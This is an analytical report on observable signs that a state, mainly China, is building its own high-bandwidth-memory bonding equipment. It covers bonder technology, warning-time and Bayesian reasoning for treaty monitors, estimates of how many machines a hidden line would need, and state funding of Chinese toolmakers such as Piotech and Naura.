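# Observable signs of a state program to build its own chip-packaging equipment

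## Memory stacking, its machines and why a monitor would watch them

Chip packaging is the manufacturing stage that joins finished pieces of silicon to one another and to the board that carries them. AI processors have made it much harder because they depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. A few companies sell the machines that build these stacks. Monitors of an international agreement to limit AI could track chip production partly by tracking those machines, but they would lose track of production in a state that built its own.

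Such a program still leaves traces: state investment, patents, hiring, component imports, trade-fair exhibits, tenders, tool deliveries and, at the end, finished memory. An outside monitor needs to know how much each trace shows, how early it appears, and whether following all of them would give warning before the state has a working, uninspected production line. China is the main case because its firms are now developing most of the machines involved.

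### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor can often calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, which leaves it idle. Ordinary DRAM, a computer's working memory, sits on separate chips and reaches the processor across the motherboard through fairly narrow channels. A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the processor on a shared slab of silicon, the interposer, and exchanges data with it over far more wires at once. SK hynix, the South Korean firm that leads the market, told a 2026 engineering conference that HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as the previous one. It gave HBM4's bandwidth as about 2,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 460 for the much older HBM2E (ServeTheHome, *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026).

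HBM now accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), and every major AI chip maker uses it. SK hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron control 97% of production.

### Building a stack

A stack begins as wafers, the round silicon discs on which a factory prints hundreds of identical chips. An unpackaged chip is called a die. In the sequence SK hynix described, the manufacturer etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias will connect the stacked dies vertically, and an HBM4 part has more than 20,000 of them. The manufacturer then adds wiring, grinds the wafer thin, finishes its back side, cuts it into dies and tests them.

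The memory dies have to be made very thin. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, caps an HBM4 stack at 775 micrometres, roughly the thickness of one unthinned wafer. Sixteen memory dies and the base die beneath them, which handles traffic with the processor, have to fit within that height. That leaves about 45 micrometres per layer, including the joints. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* gives 30 to 50 micrometres for the dies themselves. Silicon that thin warps easily, and a warped die makes uneven contact with the next one.

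Manufacturers then join the dies, and each join can fail. If each join succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, a stack with *n* joins is intact with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per join, a stack with twelve joins survives about 89% of the time. At 95% the figure is 54%, and at 90% it is 28%. An unrecoverable defect in one die also ruins the whole stack, so manufacturers want to test each die before stacking it. SK hynix tests every finished stack again before it is mounted on an interposer, because finding a bad stack later wastes other expensive silicon too.

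### What the bonders do

The central machine in all this is the bonder, which aligns chips or wafers and joins them.

A thermocompression (TC) bonder uses heat and pressure to join chips through tiny metal bumps. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars* describes how Samsung and Micron put a non-conductive film between the dies and bond at each layer. SK hynix uses its own variant, mass reflow, which melts the solder bumps and then seals the stack in moulding material in one step. According to SK hynix, mass reflow copes better with warped dies, while the film method carries heat away better. Both need machines that place thin dies very accurately. Trade news uses the labels loosely. For example, TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026) describes both Samsung and SK hynix as using TC bonding for HBM4, so counts of TC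 bonders drawn from trade news are likely to blur the two methods.

A hybrid bonder joins two polished surfaces without bumps, pressing insulator against insulator with the copper pads aligned. The insulating surfaces stick on contact. Heating to between 200 and 300°C then makes the copper, which starts out a few nanometres below the surface, expand and fuse. According to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026), the polished surface can vary by no more than about 0.2 nanometres, and one particle smaller than a micrometre can hold the surfaces apart across many pads. Test probes also shed particles and scratch the pads, so the manufacturer may have to polish the surface again after testing.

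Hybrid bonding comes in two forms. Wafer-to-wafer bonding joins whole wafers and cuts them up afterwards. It is fast and precise because the machine aligns once for hundreds of dies, but it joins defective dies along with good ones. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, only 43% of the stacks cut from eight bonded wafers would have all their dies working, even with no bonding errors. Die-to-wafer bonding, the form HBM calls for, places individually tested dies onto a wafer. It is slower and harder to align because the machine must pick up, align and place each die separately. Besi, a Dutch toolmaker, rates its die-to-wafer machines at around 2,000 chips an hour. An announcement of a new "hybrid bonder" therefore means much less for HBM if the machine joins whole wafers.

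HBM hardly needs hybrid bonding for now. JEDEC had earlier capped the stack at 720 micrometres, and many engineers expected HBM4 to require bumpless joints to fit sixteen layers. JEDEC later raised the cap, which let manufacturers keep the bumps. TrendForce's report names sixteen-layer HBM4E, the following generation, as the earliest product likely to use hybrid bonding. Hybrid bonders attract most of the attention in China's drive, but a state content with HBM3E or even HBM4 could stack it with TC bonders. A monitor who watched only for hybrid bonders would miss that production.

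### Why an agreement might watch bonder suppliers

Enforcing an agreement that capped the scale of AI training would require knowing where the world's AI chips are and how many new ones are being made. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that such tracking is feasible because few companies handle key steps in the supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC dominates the advanced packaging of AI chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. They add that also tracking chipmaking equipment would strengthen controls on factories if the amount of computing needed for a violation keeps falling.

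Bonders are a reasonable candidate for that treatment because every HBM stack depends on them and few firms make them. South Korea's Hanmi sells a TC bonder for HBM4 production (Chiang, 2026, *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch*). Besi and its American partner Applied Materials lead in die-to-wafer hybrid bonding. Machines also matter for longer than chips do, and for this reason the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It recommend stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips. The notes argue that an AI chip is useful for a few years, while the capacity to make chips lasts much longer, and that a country could join the treaty, build up its industry and then withdraw.

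Under supplier monitoring, the toolmaker might report the serial number and destination of each bonder it sells. Inspectors would then check that the machine is at its recorded location and count what comes off the line. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes the same idea for chips and their components, a chain of custody in which firms document every transfer, backed by factory inspections.

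When a bonder is built domestically, no foreign seller reports it, no customs entry records it, and no visiting service engineer sees it running. The toolmaker and its customer answer to the same government, which can leave both of them out of its declarations. Some of the bonder's parts may still come from abroad, which is one reason to watch component imports.

Bonders are a weaker choke point than lithography, though, because ASMPT, EV Group and Hanwha Semitech also sell them. The machines also have other uses. AMD and Intel already sell processors made with hybrid bonding, so buying a hybrid bonder is not in itself evidence of memory stacking.

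No agreement of this kind is in force, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the political will for their own draft does not yet exist. Today's evidence comes from a largely open commercial drive under export controls. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales to China of HBM and of more of the equipment used to make HBM and advanced packages, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. AI Frontiers identifies a gap in those rules, which do not target hybrid bonding equipment. Chinese toolmakers have a strong motive of their own to enter the field. Because the best lithography is out of reach, denser stacking is one of the few ways left to narrow the performance gap, according to analysts cited by Hsiao (2026) in *Chinese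 chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*.

Expansion by Chinese memory makers has created a rare opportunity for local equipment suppliers, Liang and Li report in *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens*. The two largest memory makers also spent 2026 preparing stock market listings, which require disclosures, according to Global Times' *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026). Companies in that position publicise their progress and sometimes exaggerate it. A government breaching an agreement would want secrecy, so the Chinese record probably overstates how visible a hidden program would be.

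### The Chinese firms

Three of the companies that recur below make memory or stack it:

- **CXMT** (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is China's leading DRAM maker and the world's fourth-largest by capacity, according to MERICS's *Semiconductors*, an overview by a Berlin think tank.
- **YMTC** (Yangtze Memory Technologies) is China's leading maker of NAND flash, the memory used for storage, and is moving into DRAM and HBM.
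- **XMC** (Wuhan Xinxin), a contract chipmaker under YMTC's control, started a project around 2024 to package HBM with hybrid bonding, and bought equipment for about 3,000 wafers a month.

The other six make tools:

- **Naura**, a leading Chinese equipment supplier, sells etching, deposition and cleaning machines and now a die-to-wafer hybrid bonder.
- **AMEC** specialises in etching and is developing plasma dicing, which separates dies by etching instead of sawing.
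- **Piotech** makes machines that deposit thin films and has branched out into hybrid bonders.
- **Hwatsing** makes the polishing machines that flatten a wafer before bonding.
- **Maxwell**, known for solar-cell equipment, has reportedly developed a hybrid bonder for memory stacks.
- **U-Precision**, a maker of precision motion systems, offers HBM packaging equipment, though its exact range was unclear in January 2026.

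Much of the new equipment from these toolmakers was still in early validation in September 2026, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of Korean newspaper reporting.

### Seven stages from money to memory

A toolmaking program passes through recognisable stages, and each sign is easier to judge once it has a place among them.

1. **Money committed.** A state fund, a local government or a company sets money aside for bonder development.
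2. **Prototype.** A machine joins test chips in its developer's own laboratory.
3. **Tool shown publicly.** The developer exhibits or announces it.
4. **Customer validation.** A chipmaker tests the tool before accepting it for production.
5. **Repeat orders.** The same customer buys again, evidence that the first tool worked well enough.
6. **Production line.** Bonders run together with all the other machines and turn out working stacks in quantity.
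7. **Finished stacks in AI processors.** The memory reaches products that outsiders can buy and take apart.

Real programs don't follow the list neatly. Naura launched its die-to-wafer bonder in March 2026. By October, according to company filings cited in Yicai Global's *China’s Naura to Buy Semiconductor Packaging Equipment Startup for USD61 Million* (2026), the tool had passed customer verification and won volume orders. A volume order is close to a repeat order, but a customer may place one before using the machine for long. Nuohe Jianwei, the start-up Naura was buying, had already received repeat orders for its products while its main bonder was still in validation and far from mass production. A secret program would skip the public showing.

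Unmonitored packaging capacity begins at the sixth stage. The term means a working line, including its bonders, that is outside any inspection and can stack memory for enough AI chips to matter (how many machines that takes is a separate calculation). Warning time runs from when an outsider recognises the program to when this capacity begins. Waiting for the seventh stage would be too late, because the line would already have been running for some time. The seventh stage may not reveal where the line is, either. Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, while Huawei, the country's main designer of AI chips, was shipping its own HBM, whose source was not named.

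A working bonder is far from enough to produce stacked memory at scale. The production line also needs machines to etch the vias, fill them with copper, thin and polish the wafers, cut them up, clean every surface and inspect the joints, as well as a supply of suitable DRAM dies. XMC, for example, can develop the stacking process but has to get its memory dies from someone else. The steps also have to work together. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* (2026) describes this as harder than any single step, and a factory that fills its line with untried domestic tools will probably take even longer to learn how to do it. CXMT's production has relied on machines from ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, so a monitor may be able to learn a good deal about a line from foreign suppliers even if its bonders are Chinese.

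CXMT's results show how far output can lag behind tools. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report from October that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its chips were usable, compared with around 70% at SK hynix. At a 25% yield, CXMT must start 2.8 times as many chips as SK hynix to get the same number of good ones. A commercial firm would normally wait for a better yield, but CXMT is going ahead because Chinese AI chipmakers cannot get enough memory elsewhere. A government that wanted unmonitored chips badly enough could accept the same waste.

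## What counts as a warning, and how few machines would matter

### Warning time

Warning time runs from the day a monitor becomes confident that unmonitored packaging capacity is coming to the day that capacity starts working, and it has to be longer than a response takes. Suppose a hidden line will start working in January 2029 and the monitor is confident by April 2028, which gives nine months. The warning comes in time if other governments need six months to demand an inspection, argue over the result and agree on sanctions, but even a correct warning comes too late if they need a year. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) applies this standard in a mathematical model of when an intelligence analyst should raise an alarm, counting an alert that leaves less than the minimum lead time as missed.

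National Intelligence University (2024) defines warning as communication that enables decision makers to respond. Grabo (2002), who spent three decades as a strategic warning analyst for the US government, holds in *Anticipating Surprise* that no warning exists until a policymaker has received it and knows they have. Under an agreement, then, the date that matters is when the governments that must act accept the finding, possibly months after the first analyst is sure.

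Waiting for certainty uses up the time a warning is supposed to provide. In a foreword excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often fail to rise to an occasion until they are sure it is the occasion, "which is usually too late". Suppose responding costs *C*, and the loss is *L* if the capacity appears and nobody has responded in time. If a timely response prevents that loss, it is worth making once the probability of the capacity exceeds *C/L*. That threshold is 5% for an inspection request that costs a twentieth of the loss, and 50% for sanctions that cost half as much as the loss.

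Blum and Paté-Cornell's full model adds the option of waiting for one more signal and assigns each type of alert its own cost and lead time. A monitor would probably want to plan responses similarly, taking cheap steps early, when confidence is low, and expensive ones later. Grabo expected officials to be most open to early warnings based on little evidence when they could take a preliminary step, such as a diplomatic initiative, without much risk or expense.

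### What a sign is evidence of

A sign may help answer any of three questions: whether a toolmaking program exists, how far it has got, and whether the state is hiding any capacity. Good evidence on one question is easily mistaken for evidence on another. Naura's launch of its hybrid bonder proved that it had a program, and the later volume orders were evidence of progress, but neither is much evidence of whether an undeclared line is running elsewhere.

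The existence of a program in China is no longer in dispute, but its progress still matters because it determines when capacity will be available. A monitor who thinks a tool is in early validation when the customer has already reordered it will overestimate the remaining time by a year or more. Under an agreement, though, most disputes would be about hidden capacity, where public evidence is weakest.

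Grabo distinguishes an indicator, a step an adversary can be expected to take, from an indication, evidence that the adversary is taking it. The seven stages from funding to finished memory are indicators, and a published tender is an indication. Hidden capacity would need different indicators, such as bonder parts that no declared machine accounts for.

### How far a sign should move a monitor

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The monitor first writes the prior probability as odds, then multiplies by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the sign if hidden capacity exists divided by the probability of seeing it if none exists:

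*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

If we assume, for illustration, a 10% prior probability of hidden capacity, the odds are 1 to 9. A sign that is 1.2 times as likely if the capacity exists as if it doesn't raises the odds to 1.2 to 9, or about 12%. A sign that is ten times as likely raises them to 10 to 9, or about 53%. On a scale of estimative terms that Grabo prints, hidden capacity would still be "improbable" after the weak sign and an "even chance" after the strong one.

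Most signs of a bonder program in China are weak evidence of hidden capacity because an open commercial effort would produce them too. Chinese toolmakers have ordinary business reasons to file patents, recruit engineers, import parts and exhibit machines. The same imports would be far stronger evidence in a country with no memory industry. Suppose a surge in bonder patents would occur in 96% of cases where a state had hidden capacity and in 80% of cases where it had only an open industry. Seeing the surge would then raise the odds of hidden capacity by a factor of only 1.2.

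To reach a ratio of 10, a sign must be rare where there is no hidden capacity. It could appear in only 30% of cases with hidden capacity, for example, if it appeared in 3% of cases without it. Grabo judged a military preparation by asking how rare it is, including in crises that did not lead to war. She objected to the claim that all indicators are ambiguous, since some steps, such as full national mobilization, hardly ever happen except before hostilities. The equivalent for memory would be something like finished HBM in larger quantities than the declared lines could have made.

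Even a sign this good produces many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 cases involved hidden capacity, the sign would appear in 30 of them and in 27 of the 900 innocent cases. Nearly half of the alarms would be false, and 70 cases of hidden capacity would raise no alarm. Not seeing the sign would lower the probability of hidden capacity only from 10% to about 7%.

The absence of a sign is sometimes strong evidence, if the monitor had good reason to expect the sign. Blum and Paté-Cornell apply their model to the ten days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. On November 26, American listeners picked up the last radio signals that they attributed to the Japanese carriers. Several intelligence reports described the silence that followed as no indication of fleet movement. But in a study that March, two American commanders had warned that a raiding force might reach Hawaii without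 any advance notice from intelligence, and fleets in some other areas would normally have produced a lot of radio traffic. Silence was therefore more likely if the carriers were heading for Hawaii than if they were in those areas.

A Chinese toolmaker that suddenly stopped publishing patents and showing its bonder might deserve more attention than one that announced a new model, though it might also have run out of money. Grabo cautions that analysts should separate what they know did not happen from what they had no means of seeing, so a monitor with no access to a factory cannot count the factory's silence as evidence.

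### Five reports, one filing

Weak signs can add up, but slowly. Twelve independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise a 10% prior to about 50%. Real signs are seldom independent. One company filing can lead to a wire story, a trade-site summary, a broker's note and a social media thread, and any exaggeration in the filing passes into all of them. Five signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the probability from 10% to 96% if they were independent, but only to 25% if all five repeated one filing.

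Blum and Paté-Cornell deal with this by treating dependent sources as a single source. They also reassess a source's earlier reports whenever a new report changes their opinion of its reliability. If a toolmaker announces that a bonder is ready for production but its customer is still testing the machine a year later, a monitor should trust the toolmaker's previous announcements less too.

Reports from separate sources can have a common cause. A new round of American export controls could set off patent filings, hiring and parts purchases in the same quarter, whether or not the state was hiding anything. A monitor who multiplied the likelihood ratios for all three would count one event three times. A customs record and a factory inspection are more useful together because different people produce them for different purposes, and new export controls don't easily explain a mismatch between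 them.

All of these ratios are judgements. Grabo thought numbers helped analysts expose their disagreements, and she reports that it was not unusual for one analyst to put the likelihood of a course of action at 60% to 80% while another put it at 10% to 20%. She also warned that mathematical refinement does not improve poor information. The arithmetic is most useful here for guarding against treating many weak or repeated signs as proof.

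### Why people misread the signs they have

Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor is the classic account of this problem. She argued that American officials had recorded and circulated clues to Japan's intentions ("signals"), but that a mass of routine or irrelevant information ("noise") obscured what they meant. A monitor watching China's toolmakers would face a similar problem, with noise consisting largely of real bonders sold to real customers for declared production.

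Grabo found that inexperienced people blame warning failures on too little information, while experienced analysts often complain of too much. She writes that reviews after every great crisis turned up relevant facts that were available at the time but that nobody had considered. She recommended exhaustive research going back weeks and months, because an old report may become meaningful only when a new one arrives. A bonder takes years to develop, so the relevant records would go back even further. She also noticed that new indications sometimes stop appearing shortly before an attack, which makes the threat seem to recede. A hidden program could also seem to recede if its engineers stopped publishing once the machine worked.

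Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argues that major failures owe more to leaders' psychology than to analysts who overlook data, and that leaders often dismiss correct estimates. False alarms make this worse. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an Arab attack more likely than it did that October, when the attack came. The chief of staff, Elazar, had been wrong in May, and by October he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers. Betts also cites Avi Shlaim's point that if a warning leads the attacker to call off the attack, the prediction turns out false and the analysts look incompetent. An inspectorate would face the same difficulty if a state dismantled a line before the inspectors arrived.

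The literature on intelligence failures tends to assume that adequate signals exist before every surprise. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, traces to Betts the claims that accurate signals are always in the pipeline and that failures will happen anyway. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, tested the first claim and found reason to doubt it. They used about 61,000 US State Department cables on Afghanistan and Iran from 1973 to 1979, the years leading up to the Soviet invasion and the Iranian revolution. One program identified cables whose content differed sharply from others of the same period. These outliers did not cluster before the crises and were slightly more common in the first half of the period. A second program looked for shifts in the overall subject matter. It found more shifts as the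 crises approached, but they were no larger than earlier ones. If these cases are typical, analysts watching for a surprise may find no distinctive signals, and a list of signs gives them false reassurance.

The objection is weaker for a factory than for a revolution. Moscow decided on the invasion only in December 1979, so Kern and colleagues could not have found earlier traces of that decision. A packaging line takes years of physical work, because someone must design the bonder, obtain its parts, install it and run it with a dozen other machines. Their material was also a single stream of diplomatic reporting, which covered so many subjects that one strong outlier concerned trade in dried apricots, and their software measured unusual wording without assessing importance. They acknowledge most of this. Part of the objection still holds, because unusual reports are common in quiet years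 too. Kern and colleagues recommend studying baselines and departures from them. For bonders, a monitor would have to know how many parts, engineers and tools the declared industry normally uses before it could interpret an excess.

### How many bonders would be enough

How large an excess matters depends on how many machines a hidden line needs. Suppose the state wants memory for 100,000 AI chips a year, each with eight HBM stacks, and each stack with twelve memory dies. The bonders must then make 9.6 million successful placements a year, counting one for each memory die. The number of machines is:

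*bonders = successful placements needed ÷ (placements per hour × 8,760 hours × share of time running × share of placements that end in good stacks)*

If a bonder makes 500 placements an hour, runs 70% of the time, and 70% of its placements end up in good stacks, it contributes about 2.1 million good placements a year, and the state needs five bonders. If it makes 100 placements an hour and both percentages drop to 50%, it contributes 219,000 a year, and the state needs 44.

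The quantity of chips, running times, losses and stack height are assumptions, although a stack of twelve memory dies is within the range of 4 to 16 that the HBM4 standard permits, according to Eitan's *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*. Published figures exist for placement rates. The specification for Besi's *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, a thermocompression (TC) bonder with two bonding heads, gives an output of up to 1,000 units an hour and uptime above 95%. SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 3* gives an older estimate of 500 to 1,000 dies an hour for an advanced machine. *High Productivity Thermo-Compression Flip Chip Bonding*, a paper from the toolmaker Kulicke & Soffa, reports that first-generation TC bonders managed only a few hundred an hour.

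| Machine | Placements per hour | Time running | Placements ending in good stacks | Bonders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern tool at its maximum rate | 1,000 | 70% | 70% | 3 |
| Modern tool at a moderate rate | 500 | 70% | 70% | 5 |
| First-generation tool | 300 | 50% | 50% | 15 |
| Poor domestic tool | 100 | 50% | 50% | 44 |

Makers quote maximum rates, and stacking memory may be slower. At 1,000 units an hour, each of two heads has 7.2 seconds to pick up a die, align it, heat it, press it and let it cool. If each die took 30 seconds, output would fall to 240 an hour. The lowest rate, 100 an hour, has no published source and is a guess at how badly an immature machine might perform. A Chinese prototype could do better or worse.

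The loss figures are less pessimistic than they look. If failures at each join are independent, 70% of twelve-die stacks survive when 97.1% of joins succeed, and 50% survive when 94.4% do. CXMT's reported yield of 20% to 30% is far lower, but dies that fail their tests before stacking waste wafers without using time on the bonder. If all of CXMT's losses happened during stacking, the slow case would need 88 machines instead of 44.

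The number of machines needed rises in proportion to the production target. Memory for a million chips would take 45 machines on the favourable assumptions and 439 on the unfavourable ones. Sixteen-die stacks would require a third more machines. Hybrid bonders rated at 2,000 chips an hour would reduce the favourable case to two machines, although such a difficult new process would probably lose more stacks at first. A careful planner would also buy spares, because a line with five bonders loses a fifth of its output when one breaks down.

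These are small numbers for the industry. SK hynix was using about fifty TC bonders for HBM4 in late 2025, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025), which relays unnamed sources cited by the Korean outlet The Elec. The company had just ordered seven more, each with two heads, and was likely to order roughly 100 in March 2026. The order for seven was two more than the favourable case requires. XMC's tender for its HBM line covered only 16 tools.

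Trade reports often mention that ASMPT has more than 500 TC bonders installed worldwide, but they are repeating the company's own claim. ASMPT (2025) gave the figure in a December 3 press release that called this the largest installed base of any supplier, and repeated it in a separate product announcement. The figure covers every use of the machines, including logic chips. For example, the December release announced an order for 19 bonders that attach processors to their substrates. Still, five machines would be under 1% of that base, and 44 would be under 9%.

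Wallstreetcn's *Data Center Investment Boom Ripples Upstream* (2026) reports ASMPT's estimate that the world market for TC bonders was $759 million in 2024. SemiAnalysis put the price of an advanced machine at about $1.25 million, while TrendForce gives 4 billion won for SK hynix's machines, or about $2.7 million at the exchange rate of the time. At those prices, the market would have been roughly 280 to 600 machines. If an agreement required suppliers to report sales, 44 machines going to one buyer would be hard to miss, but five might go unnoticed, especially if they were second-hand.

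Such reporting would not cover domestic bonders at all, and their maker could fill the whole requirement with its first few production batches. A monitor who waits until bonders are selling by the hundred would therefore have no warning time left. To give warning, the monitor would have to become confident at around the stage of customer validation, when the evidence is still limited and the machine may yet fail.

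The bonders would be easy to hide. Besi's machine occupies less than two square metres, so 44 of that size would cover about 85 square metres, not counting access space. The supply of memory dies would be harder to hide. With half of all placements wasted, the line would use 19.2 million dies a year, which have to come from a DRAM factory. If the state took them from a declared factory, inspectors who counted dies as well as bonders would have a second chance to detect the line.

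## State investment and company filings

Funding is the first of a program's seven stages, so it should give the longest warning. In China, some of this funding is public because listed companies must announce certain deals. Three such deals from 2025 and 2026 put money into makers of hybrid bonders. The announcements are detailed and risky to falsify, but they came late.

### The Big Fund and its equipment arm

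The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually known as the Big Fund, is the central government's main vehicle for buying shares in chip companies. Its third phase, Big Fund III, dates from May 2024 and is worth 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion (Lim 2024, *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development*). The first two phases, in 2014 and 2019, together raised about the same amount. The finance ministry holds the largest stake, alongside state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments. The fund's fifteen-year term runs to 2039, so it can wait for tools that take a long time to develop.

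Big Fund III invests through smaller funds. Guotou Jixin, the fund for equipment and materials, dates from December 2024 and has 71 billion yuan, 99.9% of it from Big Fund III, according to TrendForce's *China’s “Big Fund III” Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025). A second fund, Huaxin Dingxin, covers advanced packaging and chip-design licences, and a third covers AI chips. Big Fund III's stake in a bonder maker came through the equipment fund, even though bonders are packaging machines, so a monitor could easily watch the wrong fund. By August 2026 the packaging fund had disclosed only two investments, according to TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). One was in a chip-design business and the other in a company that makes packaging substrates and assembles chips.

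The size of Big Fund III is almost no help in judging a bonder program, because bonders are cheap by the chip industry's standards. Zhang (张, 2026), in *设备龙头北方华创4.05亿收购诺合键维，先进封装布局提速*, cites a forecast by the research firm Yole that the world market for hybrid bonders will reach $397 million in 2030, which is less than 1% of the fund. A hidden line with poor domestic tools would need 44 TC bonders. At the price reported for SK hynix's machines, they would cost about $119 million, or about 0.25% of the fund. A government could pay for them out of a much smaller fund, or have a huge fund that spends nothing on bonders.

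The first Big Fund put 60% to 70% of its capital into chip manufacturing and only about 1% into equipment, TrendForce reports, whereas equipment and materials have been the most active area of Big Fund III. The change suggests that Beijing now gives toolmaking a higher priority, but equipment and materials include everything from etching machines to specialty chemicals, not just packaging tools.

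### Piotech Jianke

The first clear link between Big Fund III and a bonder appeared in September 2025, when Piotech (拓荆科技) announced that its bonder subsidiary, Piotech Jianke, would raise up to 1,039.5 million yuan. Piotech's board approved the stock-exchange filing, *关于向控股子公司增资暨关联交易的公告* (2025), on September 12. Guotou Jixin would pay up to 450 million yuan for 12.7% of the subsidiary and the right to nominate one of its three directors. Piotech would contribute the same amount and keep control. Much smaller sums would come from employees' shareholding vehicles, a local fund in the subsidiary's home city of Haining, and a venture fund linked to Hua Hong, a Shanghai chipmaker.

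The 450 million yuan is about 0.13% of Big Fund III, and the filing came about 16 months after the fund was set up. Trivium China's *The Big Fund III to make first investment in toolmaker* (2025) describes the deal as the fund's first investment. TrendForce's industry sources described it as the first *publicly disclosed* project, which is safer because a stake in a company with no listed parent might never have been announced.

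A bad half-year for the subsidiary, Piotech Jianke, is weak evidence that its tools don't work, because a young toolmaker sells a few expensive machines and often books the revenue only when the customer accepts them. Piotech Jianke had revenue of 97.3 million yuan in 2024 and lost 2.1 million. In the first half of 2025, its revenue was just 1.1455 million yuan and it lost 37.4676 million. By September 2025 its range included both wafer-to-wafer and die-to-wafer hybrid bonders, and Piotech reported that products had gone to makers of advanced memory, logic chips and image sensors.

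The size of the round is better evidence of what Piotech Jianke planned to do next. Piotech was paying 270.9 million yuan of its share by converting existing loans. Excluding those loans and the employees' contributions, the round would still bring in up to 669 million yuan in cash, enough to cover losses at the early 2025 rate for almost nine years. Piotech Jianke probably did not need that much just to keep its laboratory open, and the filing lists production capacity among the uses of the money, along with product development and running costs.

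The price is harder to interpret. The investors valued Piotech Jianke at 2.5 billion yuan before the new investment, about 26 times its 2024 revenue. An appraiser who counted only its assets valued it at 222 million yuan. A private investor paying the higher price would have to expect sales to grow quickly soon, but a state fund might pay it to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Hua Hong's fund was investing only 30 million yuan, but its stake could be more informative because a chipmaker may know from its own engineers how well a bonder performs.

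### State money that came earlier

Piotech Jianke was founded on September 30, 2020. A monitor who began tracking the company only when Big Fund III invested in it would have started five years late, after its tools had already reached memory customers.

The first Big Fund chose Piotech as an equipment maker to support as early as 2014, according to TrendForce. The fund was still a shareholder in September 2025, when it nominated two new directors to Piotech's board. Piotech disclosed this in *关于变更公司董事的公告* (2025) on the same day as the bonder deal. Piotech also lent money to its subsidiary Piotech Jianke under a June 2024 agreement. The company that develops Haining's industrial park held 4.7% of the subsidiary before Guotou Jixin became a shareholder.

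The first Big Fund bought into a maker of deposition machines that later entered a neighbouring business, so the investment doesn't show that the fund intended to pay for a bonder. But a parent company's loans can fund a tool through its riskiest years without any state fund's name appearing next to it. A monitor who wants to catch a program early should find toolmakers that already have state shareholders and check which subsidiaries they are lending to.

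### Nuohe Jianwei

Naura's purchase of Nuohe Jianwei (诺合键维) came about differently but was also announced late. On October 15, 2026, Naura agreed to pay about 405 million yuan for the whole company, which was wholly owned by an investment fund for chipmaking equipment. The Securities Times (证券时报) article *北方华创拟超4亿元并购诺合键维* reports that Nuohe Jianwei was founded in April 2025 and was still losing money, but already had repeat orders and was testing machines with several other leading customers.

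Naura had helped to create the seller. Naura (北方华创), in *关于向全资子公司增资并参与设立北京集成电路装备产业投资并购二期基金暨关联交易的公告* (2024), a filing from December 2024, listed the investors who planned to provide the fund's first 2.5 billion yuan:

| Investor | Planned contribution (million yuan) | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Naura's investment unit | 510 | Naura, under the control of the city-owned group Beijing Electronics Holding |
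| Beijing State-owned Capital Operation and Management | 500 | Beijing's state-assets commission, the sole owner |
| Funds run by Yizhuang's investment manager | 500 | The investment company of a Beijing development zone |
| Funds run by Zhongguancun Capital | 500 | Zhongguancun Development Group, which runs Beijing's main technology parks |
| Beijing Electronics Holding's investment arm | 200 | Naura's controlling group, with half the shares |
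| Two Guotai Junan funds | 200 | A Shanghai broker and a mix of other investors |
| China Securities' investment unit | 60 | A Beijing broker |
| Nuohua Capital, the fund's manager | 30 | Beijing Electronics Holding's investment arm, Naura and others |

Naura and bodies tied to Beijing's city government or its development zones account for 2.21 billion yuan of this, or 88%. Naura's chairman joined the committee that approves the fund's investments. The fund's manager is registered in the same building as Naura's investment unit, one floor up.

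The fund therefore looks much like an incubator for Naura, paid for mostly by the city. It covered the losses of an unfinished bonder for a year and a half, and Naura bought the company once customers had begun to reorder. This arrangement is not sinister, and shareholders in a listed company may prefer it. But Naura's 2024 filing, made four months before Nuohe Jianwei existed, described the fund's targets only as equipment, parts, materials, software and the like, so readers could not have learned from it that a bonder was coming.

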